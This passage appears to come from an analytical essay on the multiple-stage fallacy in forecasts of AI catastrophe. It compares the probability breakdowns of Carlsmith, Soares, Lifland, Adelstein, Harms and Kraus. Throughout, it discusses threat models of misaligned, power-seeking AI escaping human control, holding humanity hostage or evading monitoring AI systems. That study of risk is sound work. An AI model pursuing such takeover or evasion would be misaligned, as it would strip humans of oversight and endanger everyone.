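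In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, but he had earlier written that he was considering revising the fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might be more closely connected with worlds where humanity loses control. Raising that premise alone from 40% to 78% would bring the product to 10%.

### Soares's objection

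Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the report but thought its estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each of n stages a probability near one half, which pushes the product towards 1 in 2^n, or 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5%, which lies between these figures, came mostly from the method.

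The position of the 5% is weak evidence for this, because many honest estimates would fall in so wide a range. Carlsmith's probabilities also varied from 40% to 95%. If he had been choosing middling numbers, the three-premise version should have given a higher overall probability than the six-premise version. It did not, although his effort to keep the two consistent could explain that.

When Soares tried the exercise himself, he gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He thought even the higher figure was probably too low, and took the gap as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy either. The numbers were one person's quick guesses, but they show that splitting an argument into more steps can lower an estimate even when the forecaster is watching for the effect.

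The gap between Soares's two totals is still small compared with the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, which Soares attributed largely to disagreement about AI. If the first two premises are true, Carlsmith's remaining probabilities give about a 10% chance of catastrophe, and Soares's give 81%. They disagreed about how hard it is to make AI systems safe and whether society would respond well to early disasters. Soares expected society to fail to learn from them, and cited the response to the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

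In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some events do require many separate things to happen. His example was a prediction that a person will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery, which should be judged by breaking it into parts and multiplying their probabilities. He thought the skill lies in choosing parts that reflect how an argument actually works, and in making any shared cause a separate premise. For example, a forecaster who suspects that Trump is a very effective campaigner should directly estimate how likely that is.

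Carlsmith also denied that three premises were padding: that advanced AI will arrive by 2070, that making it safe will be a real problem, and that humanity will fail to solve it. A reasonable person could be unsure about each for different reasons. He agreed with Soares that shared causes might connect them, such as very rapid progress in AI or general incompetence in society, but saw no obvious link between how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Soares accepted that some arguments are conjunctive, but thought that Carlsmith had applied the idea to the wrong outcome and that survival was the one that needed several things to go right.

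## The claim that AI catastrophe is disjunctive

Carlsmith listed what would have to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, listed what would have to go right for humanity to avoid one. He put the chance of catastrophe "in our lifetimes" at more than 90%. He saw survival as the small target, whereas people who had told him they couldn't understand his confidence saw catastrophe as the small target.

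### What has to go right

Soares was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. Alignment means making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Soares grouped his conditions for survival under three headings.

The first is the state of the world. There must be some way to use an early, aligned AGI to stop other systems from destroying the world, and a leading developer must know of it and accept it. That developer also needs enough time, which probably requires either a lead of several years or rivals who are all cautious.

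The second is the technical work. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of this before they have an AGI to study.

The third is the developers' conduct. The first team to build AGI must care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great time pressure, and keep its discoveries from leaking.

If avoiding catastrophe requires every condition to hold, a single failure is enough to cause it, so someone can be fairly hopeful about each condition and still expect catastrophe.

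Soares called the list a toy model. It leaves out deliberate misuse of AI and assumes that humanity has to face the alignment problem. People might avoid the problem by, for example, building accurate computer emulations of human brains first, and Soares noted that such possibilities limit how low the chance of survival can go.

### Two accounts side by side

Anyone can rewrite an "and" question as an "or" question, so calling catastrophe disjunctive doesn't by itself establish how likely it is. Carlsmith reversed his own argument in an appendix because he thought readers might find it more prudent to give any claim a low probability. He restated his 5% chance of catastrophe as a 95% chance of survival, which could happen in any of six ways.

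Soares was not reassured. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he pointed out that a forecaster who gives each of six ways to survive an even chance will arrive at 63/64, which is the 1-in-64 problem upside down. He wanted forecasters to write a separate "and" account of survival and reconcile it with their "and" account of catastrophe. His illustration had three conditions:

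- humanity has at least 20 years to prepare (50%)
- alignment turns out to be fairly easy (75%)
- researchers take alignment seriously and competently (60%)

These multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that the numbers were not his own.

Carlsmith's premises for catastrophe cover about 5% of the probability and the three conditions for survival cover 22.5%, so about 72% belongs to futures that fit neither description. Carlsmith's method counts nearly all of those futures as survival, and Soares's example counts all of them as catastrophe. A forecaster who lists only the steps to catastrophe, or only the conditions for survival, can easily overlook the choice of how to count the rest.

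Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that humanity doesn't strictly need all three conditions. It might survive even if AGI arrived within 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and has a 30% chance when any of them fails, its overall chance is 46%, about twice the product of the three conditions' probabilities.

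The same test applies to Carlsmith's premises. He thought a catastrophe outside them would most likely involve people building AI without strong incentives to do so, or failing at alignment even though it was easy. He doubted that such cases made up as much as half of the total risk. Even if they did, his 5% estimate would only double to 10%.

Soares's longer list is more vulnerable to the objection, part of which he conceded. He wrote that a very good technical solution might make up for poor teamwork or poor global coordination. If two independent conditions each have a 30% chance of holding, there is a 9% chance that both hold but a 51% chance that at least one does, which is enough when either can substitute for the other.

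The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a related complaint. He thought its framing leads readers to consider whether some particular AI system will disempower humanity, when they should ask how likely it is that nobody will ever deploy such a system. Lifland wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a position where catastrophe had become extremely unlikely, much as players of strategy board games often think about "win conditions", positions from which they can expect to win.

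The number of developers shows why this could matter. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of deploying a system that escapes human control. A reader who pictures one developer will think the danger small, but if the developers are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 65%. (Real developers share methods and face similar rules, which would bring the figure down.)

Carlsmith replied that a broad focus on winning would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse well-behaved AI. He agreed that reaching a state where nobody deploys dangerous systems was important and that his report could have emphasized it more.

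Lifland also assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises (65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%) and got 30%. Carlsmith had got 5% from the same premises, and Soares 69%. Multiplying stages may lower estimates, but people who use the same stages can clearly still disagree widely about AI risk.

### Survival has common causes too

Soares expected readers to accuse him of Silver's mistake in reverse, and he granted that his conditions depend on one another. They are linked mainly by humanity's general competence. A world that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances.

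The difference can be enormous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case it has a 99% chance of meeting each condition, and a 90% chance that it is not, in which case it has a 30% chance of meeting each. Each condition, considered alone, then has a 37% chance of being met. Multiplying ten of these chances gives a 0.005% chance of survival, but the correct answer is 9%. Extra conditions soon make little difference, because an incompetent humanity has almost certainly failed already and a competent one will probably meet the rest. Soares likewise concluded that however many problems he listed, his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

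This concession removes most of the support that the length of the list seemed to give his 90% estimate, which now rests on a judgment about competence. A reader who gives humanity a 40% chance of being competent, and accepts everything else in the example, should put survival at 36%. Soares acknowledged that one thing could defeat his whole argument, namely humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

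His main evidence was the American response to COVID-19. The federal government, he wrote, banned private testing, warned citizens against using protective equipment and confiscated what states had bought. He also thought that most alignment work did not even try to address the deadliest problems. In his earlier exchange with Soares, Carlsmith had suggested that the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were instructive, since the accidents were much smaller disasters. A few crises in other fields are weak evidence for either man's view of how people would respond to dangerous AI.

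One reader objected that Soares's list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from MIRI, where Soares works, makes another "or" argument on a closely related point. It argues that AGI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because it might have many different advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough. But a longer list of advantages strengthens the argument only if each one really is enough, and a single obstacle could block several of them. If new weapons required slow physical experiments, for instance, faster thinking and better mathematics might both achieve less than expected.

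Pessimists can also write their case as an "and" argument. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues that, unless there is a breakthrough in alignment, early AGI systems won't value human survival for its own sake, and that systems that don't value it will want to kill everyone if they can. It also argues that, unless there is a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, developers will make these systems powerful enough to succeed. If each of these three claims had a 95% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold would be 86%. So a high estimate of catastrophe can also come from a short chain of claims that the forecaster finds very likely.

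### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

A fictional dialogue about AI risk shows how a list of conditions can make success look hopeless. Doomimir, the pessimist, supposes that two dozen things change as AI goes from being too weak to kill everyone to being strong enough. He argues that even if people prepare for three-quarters of the changes, some of their solutions will fail on the first try. Simplicia, the optimist, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy.

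She imagines someone splitting a claim with a true probability of 90% into 24 parts. Giving each part 95% sounds generous, but if people treat the parts as independent, the product is only 29%. To get back to 90%, they would have to give each part about 99.6%, which sounds rash. Simplicia adds that a skeptic could once have "proved" that AI would never make attractive pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, composition and color right all at once. But these problems were not independent, and AI can now make such pictures.

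A commenter noted that developers improved image generators over many attempts, and nothing terrible happened when a picture came out badly, whereas Doomimir worries about a test that humanity cannot repeat. This difference is a good reason to doubt the comparison, but it doesn't show that the 24 changes are independent or that 95% is the right figure for each.

A short online post used the name "reverse multiple-stage fallacy" for a similar error, in which someone divides an event into many mutually exclusive ways it could happen, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds them up. If twenty possibilities each have a true probability of 1%, the total is 20%, but someone who puts each at 3% will get 60%. According to the post, people rarely seem to do this calculation openly. More often, they just say that the case for something is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

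The author added that a disjunctive argument is not wrong merely because it is disjunctive. The total is too high only if people also overestimate the parts.

### Five stages and a 2.6% risk

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether a forecaster has made either mistake. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humanity. In a review of the book, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, named five things that could prevent this and estimated how likely each was to work if the others had not.

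| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near-disaster makes people shut AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

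Adelstein considered even 2.6% an outrageous risk and wanted the world to do much more about it. He argued that he had avoided the multiple-stage fallacy by conditioning explicitly. He also argued that his stages differed from Silver's, because Trump would very likely get through the remaining stages if he got through the first three, whereas misaligned AI would not guarantee that everyone died.

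Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026) that saying "I am conditioning" is not enough. He complained, among other things, that Adelstein had left out other routes to catastrophe. People might use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, a single rogue system might hold humanity hostage, or AI might gradually outcompete people and push them out of power. This objection applies only partly to the 2.6% estimate, which Adelstein meant to cover misaligned AI. Adelstein had separately estimated about an 8% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI.

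Harms also objected to Adelstein's appeal to an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general estimate that ignores the details of the case. He imagined someone who splits the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, because 99% feels reasonable for a year nobody knows much about. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of catastrophe within the century. This is the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, and it supports Harms's point that an estimate that sounds modest for one stage may imply an extreme one for the whole.

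Harms's most specific criticism concerned the third stage. Adelstein's estimate for that stage should have assumed that ordinary training had failed. Yet his reasons for optimism included reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI system for good behavior and is already part of ordinary training. Harms thought Adelstein was counting the same evidence twice. Failure at the second stage would also suggest that alignment was harder than expected, which should lower the odds for any new method. If Adelstein cut the third stage's chance of success from 70% to 30%, his total risk estimate would rise from 2.6% to 6%.

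Harms applied Adelstein's own method to the fourth stage. Harms argued that a near-disaster would save humanity only if the AI did something frightening and people noticed, united to stop it, won, and then banned the technology more or less permanently. Harms quoted Adelstein's point, made elsewhere in the review, that five steps with an 80% chance each all succeed only about a third of the time, and called the 60% wildly overconfident.

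But these five steps also depend on one another. Governments frightened enough to unite against an AI system, and strong enough to defeat it, would probably also be willing to ban it. So Harms's objection to Adelstein also applies to his own calculation. Even accepting that calculation in full would raise the 2.6% only to 4.4%, or to about 10% if the third stage is changed too. That is a large increase for two corrections, but it is still far from the near-certainty in the book.

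Harms suggested replacing the five stages with two: humanity might not build superintelligence, and if it does, things might still turn out well. He thought Adelstein should count a ban prompted by a near-disaster under the first stage. Such a ban would support the book's case, since Yudkowsky and Soares want one. The two-stage version makes double counting harder, but it also makes it harder to see why two people disagree about the second stage.

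Harms reported some answers that Adelstein had given privately. Adelstein said that his first stage covered all time up to the very distant future, and that an AI committing a murder might be enough of a warning to trigger a shutdown. He also accepted that today's AI systems were better described as not very good at pursuing their own goals than as "nice". These answers did not settle whether his later probabilities were properly conditional.

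Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, raised the multiple-stage objection with Adelstein directly in the episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). Shapira put the risk at 50% and was not persuaded by the lower figure, though the two agreed that a global pause in AI development might be necessary. In a comment on Harms's essay, Shapira admitted being unable during the debate to identify what was wrong with Adelstein's stages.

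### Three unsettled questions

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, criticized the same book without multiplying probabilities. Kraus argued that the risk depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a pessimistic answer to all three questions, so Kraus in effect treated it as conjunctive.

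Kraus thought near-future AI might be capable enough to help with alignment research while still being safe to use. On the second question, he observed that intelligence is not the same as power. An AI system trying to take over might have to get past other AI systems that monitor it, better security at laboratories and billions of people who want to stop it. Before then, job losses, scams or attacks involving AI might alarm the public enough to lead to new laws.

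Three open questions can still leave a substantial risk if their answers are linked. If each bad answer had an independent 50% chance, all three would occur together 12.5% of the time. But Kraus identified a possible link. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were assuming a sharp jump in machine intelligence, after which alignment methods that had worked on weaker systems would suddenly fail. Such a jump would also make an AI harder to defeat and leave society less time to react. If a jump has a 50% chance, and each bad answer is 90% likely with a jump and 10% likely without one, all three occur together 36.5% of the time. Kraus considered a jump far from certain, but he also warned skeptics against declaring victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.
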